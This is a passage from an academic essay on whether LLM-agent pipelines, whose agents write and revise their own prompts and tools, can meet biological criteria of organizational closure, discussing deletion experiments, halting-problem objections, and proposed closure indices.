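Published removal experiments usually don't give the system a chance to restore what was removed. Wang and colleagues disabled one policy at a time and ran their system again. Without the Allocator's policy, accuracy on OfficeQA fell from 55.3% to 35.6%. But the policy stayed off for the whole run, so the drop is no evidence about whether the other four files could have restored it.

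### The doubt about closure outside biology

Some researchers doubt that text and code can be closed at all, so even a pipeline that passed the deletion experiment might not convince everyone. Mossio and Bich doubt that closure exists outside biology because of how complex a chemical structure has to be to steer a flow of energy and matter well enough to keep a self-maintaining network going. They infer that any material system that managed this would be biological, or on the edge of biology. They knew of no clear example among non-living chemical networks, apart from abstract and computational models such as autocatalytic sets.

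They call this an open empirical question, and their reasoning is about how hard closure is to achieve, so it doesn't show that software is incapable of it in principle. Language models also change the difficulty, because a single call to a model can produce a working tool, while making an enzyme takes many cooperating molecules. However, the complexity that makes this possible is in the model, which the pipeline doesn't produce.

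They doubt more strongly that these systems maintain their own physical basis. Prompts and tools steer calls to a model, while people supply electricity and replace failed chips. No pipeline described so far is near closure in this wider sense.

Mossio and Bich call a system non-biological if no living thing is among the constraints that make it up. A pipeline whose operators fix its tools is therefore not a counterexample to their doubt about non-biological systems, because the people help to maintain it. They do not object in principle to closed systems that contain organisms, such as ecosystems, so a team and its pipeline might together form a closed system even if the pipeline alone does not.

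### Whether closure can be an algorithm

More recently, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) have objected that closure can't be an algorithm. Their *Genealogies of organizational closure* traces the concept through logic, cybernetics and biology. They interpret closure as a circle of efficient causes by which an organism keeps making what it needs to exist. They accept that computers can simulate aspects of life, but deny that any procedure whose fixed rules determine each next state could fully describe such a circle.

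One version of their argument uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No general algorithm can answer it for every program. The argument has four steps:

1. A computation, in the strict sense, has to finish after a finite number of steps.
2. To show that a system has achieved closure in a finite time, something must check that all its causal loops are completed and that none of them hangs.
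3. For an arbitrary system, this amounts to deciding whether an arbitrary program halts.
4. No algorithm can do that, so no algorithm can guarantee closure for an arbitrary system.

The conclusion is much weaker than the claim that software can't be closed. The halting problem rules out a single method for deciding whether *every* program halts, but programmers can often prove that a particular program does. Similarly, the deletion algorithm can find the loops in any finite dependence graph in a finite number of steps. Establishing the graph's arrows is the hard part and takes experiments. A system can also be closed without verifying that it is, and no cell verifies its own closure.

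The first step is also open to doubt. Web servers run indefinitely by design, and a pipeline can do the same, even though each tool call ends. Rubin and colleagues write that the result holds only if computability requires halting. They report that Mossio and others used a definition without this requirement in 2009, and they call their own conclusions provisional.

Their remarks on current AI don't depend on the halting problem and are more persuasive. They acknowledge that agents now have lasting memory, use tools and adapt to feedback, but object that these feedback loops don't regenerate the constraints they depend on. Goals, training, evaluation criteria, computers and energy all come from outside.

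That is correct for the model and the hardware, but only partly correct for prompts and tools, which also make the loops possible. In MetaSkill-Evolve, for example, the agents rewrite the instructions that govern their rewriting. Whether the remaining outside help rules out closure depends on the criterion used for closure.

### What an artificial system would have to show

For López-Díaz and Gershenson, whether an artificial system has closure is an empirical question. Their theory of agency separates four conditions:

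- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates the constraints it needs while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings.
- **Goal-directedness:** it tends towards states in which it can continue to exist.
- **Agency:** it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings by anticipating what may happen, using an organisation that it maintains itself.
- **Open-endedness:** it can change which things it senses, what it can do and which rules it follows.

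This sense of "agent" is much stricter than the engineering one. Systems don't have to meet the conditions in a fixed order. For example, an externally directed machine can pursue a goal without being autonomous.

One of their proposed measures, the Semantic Closure Index, estimates how far a system maintains its own *interpreters*. These are the constraints that turn symbols or signals into effects, such as the molecular machinery that reads genes. For each interpreter i, let W be its importance to keeping the system going. Let "internal" be 1 if processes inside the system maintain it, and "functional" be 1 if disturbing it disrupts the link between sensing and action. Otherwise each is 0. Then:

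index = sum of (W × internal × functional) / sum of W

A pipeline might have three interpreters: a model that turns prompts into actions, a harness that carries them out, and a script that turns test results into a list of repairs. If their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, all three are functional, and the agents maintain only the script, the index is 0.2. It would be 0.5 if they also maintained the harness, and 1 if they maintained all three. These weights are invented, but any reasonable choice would give the model a large share, so a pipeline with a frozen model can't score close to 1.

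The same pipeline might do well on a different measure, the Anticipatory Modulation Index, which compares how well an observer can predict the system's actions with and without knowledge of its internal states. Knowing a planner's stored plan would make its next tool call easier to predict. For this reason López-Díaz and Gershenson don't accept any single measure as sufficient. They also require evidence that disturbing the internal states impairs the system's ability to adapt.

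They conclude that current AI systems can be highly skilled without maintaining themselves or their own interpreters. They think that to build something more like an organism, engineers would need a material that helps repair the constraints on the computation, and that adding more computation to a passive material would not be enough.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that what kind of thing something is depends on the role it plays, not on its material. According to Nisioti and colleagues, one aim of artificial life research is to build systems that could count as alive whatever their substrate. A functionalist can point out that the definition of a constraint doesn't specify a material. A prompt changes what happens in a run and stays the same while the run lasts, so it is as much a constraint as an enzyme is.

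It also doesn't matter to a functionalist that a computer can only simulate a cell, because the pipeline has real constraints of its own and isn't a model of another system. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a test script actually sorts failures, and a prompt actually changes what an agent writes next.

This is a good answer to the claim that text and code are the wrong material. It doesn't answer the point about decay, because being lost and replaced is part of a constraint's role in an organism. An enzyme would disappear if nothing kept producing it, whereas a permanent file lasts without any further work by the agents that wrote it.

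A designer could make the written parts need one another to last. Suppose the harness deleted every prompt and tool a week after its last revision. The agents would then have to keep rewriting the texts they rely on, and any text that no other part helped to renew would be gone within a week. The designer would set the time limit, but an organism doesn't choose how fast its enzymes break down either. Such a pipeline could pass the deletion experiment in both directions, even if the designer supplied its model and harness.

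Engineers have little reason to make the written parts depend on one another to last, since an important advantage of software is that it lasts without upkeep. Automatic expiry would clear out stale notes, but each forced revision could also damage a tool that still worked.
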